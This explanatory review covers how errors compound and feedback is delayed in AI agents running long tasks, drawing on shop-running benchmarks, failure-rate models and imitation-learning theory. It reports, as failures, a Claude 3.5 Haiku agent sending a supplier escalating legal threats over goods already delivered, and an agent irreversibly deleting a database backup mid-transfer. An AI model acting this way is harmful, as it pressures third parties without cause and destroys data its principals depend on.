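# Compounding errors and delayed feedback in AI agents that make long sequences of decisions

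## How decisions, errors and feedback are linked in a long task

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. It searches a website or edits a file, reads the result, and chooses the next action. On a long task, the agent often has to work with the results of its own earlier choices, so an early mistake can affect every later step. Researchers call this compounding error. The agent, or the people training it, may also wait a long time to learn whether a choice was good, which is the problem of delayed feedback. Each problem makes the other worse, because an error can go uncorrected until its effects show.

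This section uses the example of an agent that restocks a small shop. Every morning the agent reads the shelf count, the previous day's sales and the bank balance, then decides what to order. It pays when it places the order, and the goods arrive three days later. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop of this kind, a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office, for about a month. Simulated shops are better for studying errors because researchers can rerun the same trading period many times. The simulation in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) closely matches the example. A single agent stocks 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, paying when it orders and waiting three days for delivery. Four of the five language models tested finished with less than a simple rule-based ordering program did, so the task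 is still hard for recent models.

### The agent loop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools, guided by the task objective and the results of earlier passes. A step is one decision together with the result the agent observes. A trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. The policy is the rule, here usually the trained model, that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action.

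In symbols, write s(t) for the true state of the shop at step t, o(t) for what the agent observes of it, and u(t) for the action. Then:

u(t) is drawn from π( · | o(0), u(0), …, u(t−1), o(t) )

s(t+1) is drawn from P( · | s(t), u(t) )

The first line is the policy π, and the second is the environment P. The agent observes only o(t), not s(t), so this is a partially observable decision process.

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps it requires. The word "dependent" matters: a hundred unrelated sums make a long list, not a long horizon. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of work on long tasks, treat horizon as a property of the task rather than of whatever system attempts it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, make that precise by counting the fewest effective actions an optimal policy would need. Their example is finding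 and buying wireless headphones under $200, which takes eight. An agent that flails through fifty actions on a simple task is failing at a short-horizon task many times over. (The similar-sounding "time horizon" measures something else, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.)

### Three routes from one decision to the next

Most obviously, a decision affects later ones by changing the environment. If the agent orders 80 boxes of crisps when it needed 8, it starts the next day with a full storeroom and less money, and has to make its next decisions under those conditions. A decision can also affect things far removed from the original choice. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online store for 365 days. In the simulation, bad reviews and late shipments on one product lower the whole store's rating, which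 reduces demand for every other product on sale.

A decision also persists in the agent's context, the text the model reads before it acts, and in any notes the agent has saved. The past u's in the policy line above represent this record, which can do damage even where the environment has barely changed. In one MerchantBench run, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly inferred that removing weak listings would concentrate customer traffic on the remaining ones, when each listing had its own independent demand. The belief stayed in the agent's memory, and the store shrank from 47 active listings on day 54 to three on day 322, although nothing in the market forced the agent to shrink it.

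Missing context can also mislead an agent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a simulated year of online retail and deleted the oldest exchanges whenever the transcript reached 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Agents could keep up to 20 notes that were safe from deletion, and they used about 2% of their tool calls on them. By June, an agent could therefore have lost a supplier's best price from March. For 16 of the 18 models, the price paid on repeat orders showed no clear fall over the year. Fan and colleagues list the deletions as one possible reason, but their data cannot separate it from the others.

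A decision can also close off later options. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished transferring the data, so it could not undo the mistake. Running out of cash has a similar effect in the shop that agents run in E-Commerce Bench. Two runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before they had received any revenue.

Closed options are formally a special case of a changed environment, but they deserve separate treatment because the agent cannot reopen them. It can fix a wrong note by looking again and work off surplus crisps by ordering fewer, but it cannot restore the lost backup.

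### Random error and bias

How much a small error matters depends on what happens to it afterwards. A one-line model captures a good part of this:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + b

Let e(t) be the shop's excess stock, measured in days of normal sales. The agent places one order a day and over-orders each time by a hundredth of a day's sales, so the new error at each step is b = 0.01. The multiplier a is the fraction of the existing excess that carries over to the next step. An agent that subtracts a tenth of the excess from its next order has a = 0.9, and one that ignores the excess has a = 1. The multiplier exceeds 1 only if the excess itself raises orders. This would happen if the agent forecast demand from its own past orders instead of from sales, because each inflated order would raise the next forecast.

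If the excess starts at zero, it is b(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) after n steps, or n·b when a = 1. The table gives the excess after 100 steps, along with two comparisons. In the first, the errors are random and independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. In the second, there is a single error of 0.01 at the start and no errors after that.

| Multiplier a | Steady bias, b = 0.01 | Random errors (typical size) | One early error of 0.01 |
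|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.05 | 26 | 4 | 1.3 |

With a = 0.9, the excess settles near b/(1 − a), a tenth of a day's sales, however long the run lasts. With a = 1, it reaches a full day's sales. With a = 1.05, it reaches about 26 days' sales, which is risky to hold because some AutoVend products expire 30 days after they reach the warehouse.

Random errors partly cancel. When a = 1, their typical total after 100 steps is 0.01 × √100, or 0.1, a tenth of what the steady bias produces. The gap widens with length, because a run four times as long accumulates four times the bias but only twice the noise. So an agent that always errs in the same direction typically ends up much further off than an equally inaccurate one whose errors are random. This difference matters somewhat less once a exceeds 1, because the noise then grows exponentially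 too, as does a single error on the first day.

The recursion is a simplification, since a real agent has no single a and its mistakes can rarely be measured on one scale. Growth of 5% a step also has to stop eventually, if only because storage space is limited. The value of a can also exceed 1 for reasons unrelated to stock, such as when errors lead a policy into situations unlike those it was trained on, which researchers call covariate shift.

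Still, the recursion helps interpret actual runs. In one AutoVend run, an agent using Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of these products had no recorded sales in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of them when the agent ordered another 80. The surplus did not reduce the next order, which is roughly how the recursion behaves at a = 1 with a large b. This is a single run, and AutoVend's designers warn that such cases do not establish how common the behaviour is.

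### Three kinds of delay

Writers on long tasks use "delayed feedback" for at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar form of delayed feedback is an outcome that the agent or its trainers learn only at the end. In MerchantBench, the agent gets 730 decision windows over the year, every intermediate reward is zero, and the score is the store's net assets once the last orders have settled. Individual decisions within a run can also have late outcomes. Fan and colleagues followed one 40-unit order that cost 2,447 yuan on the day the agent placed it and brought in its first cash on day 16. By then the agent had made many other decisions without knowing how that one would turn out.

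A different problem arises when an observation describes an earlier state of the world. In E-Commerce Bench, each morning's sales figures reflect the previous day's prices and stock. Delivery times cause the same problem. Suppose a shelf is 20 units short on Monday, deliveries take three days, and there are no new sales. The agent orders 20 units on Monday, then 20 more on both Tuesday and Wednesday because the shelf is still short. Monday's order fills the gap on Thursday, and 40 unwanted units arrive over the next two days. Each shelf count was accurate but left out the orders in transit, and the agent acted as though it were complete. The standard fix is to count goods in transit as stock, as AutoVend's rule-based program does.

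In Backlund and Petersson's tests of models from early 2025, agents would read a confirmation email with an expected delivery date, then try to restock on the morning of that date, when the goods might not arrive until later in the day. When restocking failed, waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but several agents treated the failure as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods had arrived, and then emailed the supplier daily with escalating legal threats over products that had since been delivered. Newer models seem to respond more calmly. On day 170, the AutoVend simulator rejected all 49 of Kimi K3's shelf allocations because the products it was trying to shelve were short in the warehouse and an order was still in transit. The agent ended the day and waited for the delivery.

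The remaining kind of delay affects training, not the run itself. Suppose a developer improves the shop agent by reinforcement learning, adjusting the model to favour actions that led to higher reward. Runs in Vending-Bench mostly took five to ten hours, so a developer who updated the model every hour would be learning from decisions made by a version five to ten updates old. This gap is known as policy lag. It doesn't arise within the shop benchmarks, because the model's weights stay fixed and an agent can improve only by making better use of its context and notes.

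### Missing feedback, and feedback on steps

Some evidence never arrives, however long the agent waits. AutoVend hides unmet demand, so recorded sales equal customer demand or shelf stock, whichever is smaller. If the agent stocks ten bottles of water and sells all ten, it learns only that demand was at least ten. If it takes ten as its estimate and keeps stocking ten, it will keep selling ten, and the consistent data will look like confirmation. To discover the error, the agent would have to do something different, such as stocking twenty for a week. This kind of mistake is a bias in the sense above, because it has the same direction every day.

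In intermediate cases, the agent gets evidence of an error but cannot tell which decision caused it. In E-Commerce Bench, some fraudulent suppliers send defective goods, which customers eventually return. The simulator blends the defect rate across all stock of the same product, so an agent that buys a product from both honest and dishonest suppliers can see the loss in its accounts but cannot tell from the returns which supplier cheated it.

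Feedback can be classified by what it covers, separately from when it arrives. An outcome signal, such as pass or fail or the shop's final net assets, is feedback on the whole run, while a process signal is feedback on an individual step. Process signals often arrive promptly and outcome signals late, but a process signal can also be late. In MerchantBench, for example, a refund request may reach the agent long after the sale, yet it concerns one identifiable order. With an outcome signal, somebody still has to work out which steps caused the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

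Immediate process signals also have limits. A simulator may reject an order because the warehouse is empty, but it can accept an order that is possible and unwise, as it did with the 80 extra units in the Kimi K3 run. An agent may also correct a rejected step and later repeat the mistake. In another AutoVend run, GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, requested four units of a product at each of four sites when only three units remained. After the rejection, it correctly allocated the three units to one site. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and then the same correction.

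Researchers disagree about how errors accumulate and about what an agent, or its trainers, can learn from late outcomes. The first dispute is over whether every step carries about the same risk of ruining the run, whether one error makes the next more likely, or whether agents catch most errors before they spread. In terms of the recursion, they disagree about the value of *a* and whether it changes during the task. On the second dispute, Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the horizon grows, and that researchers have responded by building step-level signals to replace it. The opposing view is that a final result is enough to learn from, given enough runs.

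## The case that every step carries the same risk of failure

On the simplest view of compounding error, every step has the same small chance of ruining the run, and nothing the agent does later can save it. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the run succeeds with probability

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 90% of the time. Despite this difference, it would be hard to tell the two agents apart by testing them on single steps.

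The equation also works in reverse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
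| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to minus the per-step error rate, so the 50% column is roughly 0.69 divided by that error rate. An agent with a tenth of the error rate can therefore handle tasks about ten times as long. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds about 62 steps to the length of task an agent can complete half the time, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about another 624.

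### Good news or bad news for long tasks

Sinha and colleagues treat this as good news. Suppose the length of task an agent completes half the time starts at one step and keeps doubling. Per-step accuracy then has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and so on, with each gain smaller than the last. On a test of short questions, progress would seem to be running out even while the length of feasible tasks kept doubling.

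*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a reason to expect the doubling to continue. Error rates typically fall as a power law in the computing power that developers use for training, and that amount has grown exponentially. The error rate therefore falls exponentially over time, so task length rises exponentially. The forecast depends on both trends continuing, and the pⁿ model gives no reason why either should.

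Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula. He applied it to autoregressive language models, which generate text one token at a time, with each one based on those before it. His slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), show a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposes a redesigned system that uses a model of the world to search for a sequence of actions that meets its objective, and only then acts.

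Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that half of all answers would still be correct at a length of about 70 tokens if the error rate e is 1%, and at about 700 tokens if e is 0.1%. Seven hundred tokens is roughly a page of English, so even the lower rate would make half of all one-page answers wrong.

LeCun's argument depends on which errors e counts. If a correct answer is one with no wrong tokens, then by definition an answer that leaves the smaller tree can't return to it. But most users care whether the answer ends up right. By that standard, an answer stays in the tree if the model later corrects its mistake, so e should count only the tokens from which the model fails to recover. The rate of such tokens could be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, and LeCun's slides give no estimate of it.

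The usual complaint about the argument is that errors aren't independent. LeCun concedes as much. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls independence "a very strong assumption", and according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides of September 2025 state it next to the formula. But the argument can do without it. Let h(t) be the chance of a fatal error at step t, given none so far. Then for any process at all,

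P(success) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If the risk of failure h(t) is at least e at every step, the chance of completing n steps is at most (1 − e)ⁿ, however the errors are related. The argument therefore needs a minimum risk above zero that holds at every step. Without one, the chance of success need not fall to zero. For example, if the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the chance of success never drops below one half, even on an endless task.

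Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might return to correct answers after an error because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people will ask, but the possible prompts vastly outnumber any training set, and the model can produce nonsense on prompts outside it. This is a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar prompts, but it is much weaker evidence that the thousandth token of a familiar task is as likely to be wrong as the first, which is closer to the assumption behind the formula.

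The formula alone cannot settle whether long tasks are out of reach. LeCun is right that for any fixed e above zero, the chance of success falls toward zero as the number of steps grows. But Sinha and colleagues point out that if developers keep reducing e, agents can take more and more steps before success becomes unlikely. A prediction that researchers can check without first knowing e would help.

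### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is always the same. The minutes are the time a human would need for the work, regardless of the agent's speed. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents, whose suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning.

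Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule. If λ is the hazard rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

This is pⁿ with very small steps, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. An hour-long task carries the same risk whether it is treated as one job or six consecutive ten-minute jobs. The agent's time horizon at 50% success, T(50), is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

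To find the time horizon at some other success rate s, set S(t) equal to s and divide by the same expression for 50%. The hazard rate cancels:

T(s) / T(50) = ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The ratio should therefore be the same for every agent, strong or weak. For 80% success it is 0.223/0.693, or 0.32. For 99% it is 0.01005/0.693, or 0.0145, about one seventieth. (The columns of the earlier table stand in the same ratios.) The best agent in METR's data at the time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, which gives these predictions:

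| Success rate | Fraction of the 50% time horizon | Prediction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds |

If the model is right, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour will succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. METR estimated at the time that these horizons doubled about every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that pace, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

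METR's estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% figure instead of the predicted third. Ord considered that close enough given the noise in the data. But this is a fairly weak test, because 80% is close enough to 50% that curves of quite different shapes can pass near both points. The 99% prediction is a much stricter test, but it would require very short tasks and many attempts, since an agent that fails 1% of the time is hard to tell apart from one that fails 3% of the time over 20 runs.

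Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, though better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one adjustable number, while METR's curve has two, but he ran no formal comparison and called the evidence "merely suggestive".

METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days. This is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. A constant hazard rate that halves every seven months would produce this result, but as Ord himself notes, so would any other pattern of risk if progress reduced the risk by the same factor at every point in the task.

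The human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate so well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord left two explanations open. People may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, or the curve may mix strong and weak participants. In the second case, each participant could have a constant hazard rate, but the strong ones would make up more of those still succeeding as tasks got longer, which would flatten the combined curve.

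Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He credited a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton.

### Where the assumptions are plausible

The pⁿ model assumes that one error makes the task fail, that the agent never repairs an error, that all steps are equally risky, and that errors are independent. A task can satisfy some of these assumptions and badly violate others.

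One invalid step breaks a mathematical proof, and one wrong addition makes a long sum incorrect. But an agent running a shop can order too many crisps, lose some money and carry on, and its score at the end of the year is an amount of money, with no pass mark. Even tasks with a strict pass mark can include many steps that don't matter much. If only 10 steps out of 100 can cause the run to fail, an agent with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% if all 100 can.

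The assumption that agents never repair errors fits actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a backup or sending money to a fraudulent supplier. It fits programming much less well, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. When Lean rejects a step, the AI system can go back and generate another.

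A defender of the model can reasonably reply that only the errors the agent fails to repair should count. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and promptly fixes 90% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. The curve keeps its shape but is stretched over longer tasks. However, single-step tests then no longer measure the error rate used in the formula. This reply also weakens one of Ord's inferences. He took the exponential pattern as indirect evidence that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", but an agent that fixes a steady 90% of its mistakes would produce an exponential pattern too.

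Equal risk is most plausible when the agent repeats the same operation. Sinha and colleagues built a task like this, in which models received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the model looked up a given word's number and added it to a running total. Most real projects are less uniform. A software task might have 99 routine steps, each 99.9% reliable, and one difficult design decision that the agent gets right half the time. The agent would succeed on 45% of attempts. Under the constant-risk model, doubling the task's length by adding 100 routine steps would square the success rate, reducing it to 21%. The true figure would be 41%, because the longer task still contains only one difficult decision.

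It is reasonable to assume that errors are independent when they are occasional slips with no common cause, such as misreading a digit, but not when a single misunderstanding affects the whole run. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, the same as that of the agent at the start of this section, yet it completes 99% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. For the same average accuracy, an agent completes more tasks when its errors cluster in a few runs than when they are spread evenly across all of them.

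The chance of an error may also depend on how far the run has gone. The running-sum task should fit the pⁿ model about as well as any task could, since every step is alike and one wrong addition normally spoils the total. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B made almost no mistakes on the first addition when it answered without written-out reasoning. With a steady 99% accuracy, its chance of a flawless run would have stayed above one half for 68 turns. That chance actually fell below one half within 15 turns, because the model became less accurate as the run went on.

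## The case that one error makes the next more likely

One possible cause of Qwen3-32B's declining accuracy in the running-sum test is the length of the transcript, which grows with every turn, since language models often perform worse on long inputs. Another is the model's own mistakes, which accumulate in the transcript and may lead to more mistakes. The idea that errors cause more errors is older than language models, and it leads to a different formula, in which the expected damage can grow with the square of a task's length.

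### ALVINN and covariate shift

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network received a coarse image of the road ahead and returned a steering direction. The paper *ALVINN* describes a version he trained on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. It drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

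Pomerleau later trained the network on a person's driving, with the camera image as the input and the driver's steering direction as the correct answer. About five minutes of driving was enough. But his *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a problem with this method: a good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the training images never show the road from near the edge, and the network never learns how to steer back. When the network drives, the van will sooner or later stray a little from the centre. The camera image then looks unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next steering direction less reliable, and a bad steering direction can take the van further off course.

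This is covariate shift, the difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those its own actions lead it into. A low error rate on the training examples does not prevent it, because those examples all show the car in the middle of the road. If the human drives more carefully, the gap gets worse, because the training data then includes even fewer examples of recovery.

Pomerleau manufactured the missing examples. His software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the correct steering direction to match. The network could then learn how to return from as far as 1.75 metres off centre, although nobody had driven there. Networks trained this way drove for up to half a mile, at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. This method relies on simple geometry, though. Calculating what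 an expert would do is much harder in a shop overstocked with crisps, or in a half-edited program.

### The cost of never recovering

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad covariate shift can get. Suppose a policy has learned by imitating an expert, and in the situations the expert meets, it chooses a different action from the expert's with probability ε. The task has H steps (the n of the pⁿ model), and the policy loses at most one point for each step that goes wrong.

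Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. Until its first error, the learner has done what the expert would do, so the chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, the learner is lost from then on. It gets step t and every later step wrong, which costs H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

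expected loss = Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

If εH is small, the powers of (1 − ε) are all close to 1, and what remains is ε times the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to H. So:

expected loss ≈ εH²/2

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 5 lost steps. If each error affected only its own step, the expected loss would be εH, or 0.1 steps. The table gives exact values for the same error rate.

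| Steps | Expected loss if each error costs one step | Expected loss if the agent never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

If the agent never recovers from an error, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 90. The loss grows by a smaller factor from 100 steps to 1,000, because most runs have gone wrong by step 1,000 and a run can't lose more steps than it has.

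The chance of a flawless 100-step run is 90% in both columns, as in the pⁿ model. The columns differ in the other 10% of runs. Such a run usually loses one step if the agent recovers at once, and about half its steps on average if it never recovers. A pass/fail test that allows no errors would not detect this difference. Checking every step across many runs would reveal it, because without recovery the error rate climbs from 0.1% at the first step to 9.5% at the hundredth as more runs are lost.

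Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the formal result as an extra cost of at most εH², twice the informal estimate. They also describe an example, published by Kääriäinen in 2006, that is closer to language models than to driving. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the previous correct item, with error rate ε. At test time it receives its own previous output instead. Its expected number of mistakes over H items is then:

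H/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε)

The same formula describes a string of yes/no answers in which each answer depends on the one before. One slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip makes them right again. If the program slips on average once in a thousand items (ε = 0.001), it gives 4.7 wrong answers on average over 100 items. On a very long sequence, about half of its answers are wrong at the same slip rate.

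### How the worst case relates to ordinary tasks

The quadratic bound is an upper limit on the loss, not an estimate of what a typical agent will lose. It shows that a policy that makes few errors on an expert's examples can still make many when it acts alone. But the calculation above reaches εH²/2 only by assuming that the learner never recovers from an error, and on many tasks it can.

Suppose an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the loss to u steps. Ross and colleagues show that the learner's expected loss is then at most uHε steps more than the expert's, a bound that grows in proportion to the task's length, H. With u = 5, an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is half a step instead of five. But ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. That rate can't be measured from expert demonstrations alone, and it could be much higher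 than the rate on the expert's own examples.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that even on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic loss, an imitator would lose nothing after seeing one expert run. Ross and Bagnell assumed a policy with a given error rate and did not ask whether a sensible learner would end up with that policy.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that on some tasks, loss must grow quadratically with the number of steps, H. For a task with S possible situations and N expert runs to learn from, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to S·H²/N for any learning method. Letting the learner ask the expert for advice during its own runs doesn't remove the H² from this worst case. If the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to each action, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is at most proportional to S·H^1.5/N.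 At 100 steps, the change in the power of H alone reduces the loss by a factor of ten.

These proofs rely on tasks designed to be difficult, where the learner can do no better than guess in an unfamiliar situation. They don't show how many real tasks are like that, and some theorists now dispute that errors in ordinary imitation must grow quadratically with the length of the task. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model's errors make its next error more likely.

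### When a model reads its own output

Much of a language model's training is predicting the next token in existing text. When the model works as an agent, it continues a transcript that it partly wrote. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) note that covariate shift can therefore occur in the agent's text as well as in its environment. For example, an agent may fill its context with false starts without changing anything in the program it is working on.

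Language models can also repeat mistakes in familiar situations. ALVINN was at risk when the road looked unlike its training images, but a document full of wrong sums may look familiar to a language model, and the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They suggest that this is related to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. That ability is useful when the examples are correct, but the model's own wrong answers can also serve as examples.

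Researchers can't easily tell whether one error makes the next more likely just by watching agents work. When errors cluster in a few runs, one may have caused the next, but they may equally share a cause, such as a misread instruction. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control which errors appear in the model's context.

### Planting errors in the transcript

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task to remove two common sources of failure, poor planning and missing knowledge. The words given on each turn act as the plan, and a dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

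The researchers first let the models run without interference, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. Each model made 100 runs. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy then declined, faster in the smaller models. A turn counted as correct if the model made the right change to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so unlike in Kääriäinen's example, one early mistake didn't automatically turn every later answer into an error.

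Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two unrelated numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, accuracy fell slowly. It fell further when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones in the same format. They set the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy on a later turn, such as turn 100. If every past answer is correct, any decline since turn 1 must come from the length of the transcript. If the length stays fixed and accuracy falls as the share of wrong answers rises, the wrong answers must be the cause.

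Even with a fully correct history, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is long-context difficulty. Accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently further as the share of planted errors rose, which is self-conditioning. Because the researchers chose the errors, a common cause such as a misread instruction can't explain the second result. This makes it much stronger evidence of self-conditioning than a count of clustered mistakes, although planted errors may not affect a model exactly as its own do.

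Self-conditioning can only affect a run after the model's first mistake, because until then the model has no mistakes to imitate. The steep early fall in Qwen3-32B's chance of a flawless run must therefore have come from errors it made after a correct history, and the experiment doesn't show that self-conditioning shortens flawless runs. Self-conditioning does most damage on tasks where the agent could still have done well after a mistake.

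A simple model shows how large the damage might be. Let f be the share of earlier steps that were wrong, and suppose that

chance of an error on the next step = ε + k·f

where k measures the strength of self-conditioning. If k is below 1, the average error rate climbs from ε toward ε/(1 − k). Take ε = 1%. With k = 0.5, the error rate averages 1.9% by step 100 and levels off at 2%. With k = 0.9, it averages 4.7% by step 100 and is still rising slowly toward 10%. The chance of a flawless 100-step run is 37% in both cases, the same as with no self-conditioning at all. So one error can make the next more likely without sending every run out of control. Real models needn't follow a straight line, but planting errors at different rates is a way to measure something like k.

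### Larger models and models that reason first

Model size had opposite effects on the two problems. With a correct history, larger models were more accurate at turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were nearly perfect, so scale had largely solved the long-context problem for transcripts of this length. But all three became less accurate as the share of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern their context contains.

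Training a model to reason before it answers made a bigger difference. Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode, which developers train by reinforcement learning, stayed about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every previous answer was wrong. Ordinary Gemma 3 models that were only asked to think step by step still became less accurate as the planted errors increased. That comparison is less clean, because the researchers had to generate artificial reasoning to go with the planted answers. Correct reasoning would have contradicted the wrong ones.

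Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for the thinking models' resistance. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, which may weaken the models' tendency to simply continue the text. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models have less earlier text to imitate. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

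The researchers' attempts to help models without this training also suggest that past answers cause later errors. Showing a model only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, and a shorter window worked better. This method suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing was less successful. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns, but the checks used up their context window and their accuracy later collapsed. Thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

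If thinking models avoid self-conditioning by ignoring their earlier answers, the result may not carry over to long projects. A model can ignore its old totals when the numbers it needs are still in the prompt, but this is harder for an agent that has run a business for a year, because its old conclusions are often all that remains of what it learned. One MerchantBench agent, for example, kept shrinking its store because of a false belief in its memory. This is another way for one error to produce more, though it isn't quite self-conditioning, because the agent was acting on a mistake instead of imitating one.

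Reasoning also let models do far more within a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written-out reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models from 2025, the results were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. Because this test covers only a single turn, it gives little evidence of how a model responds to errors from earlier turns.

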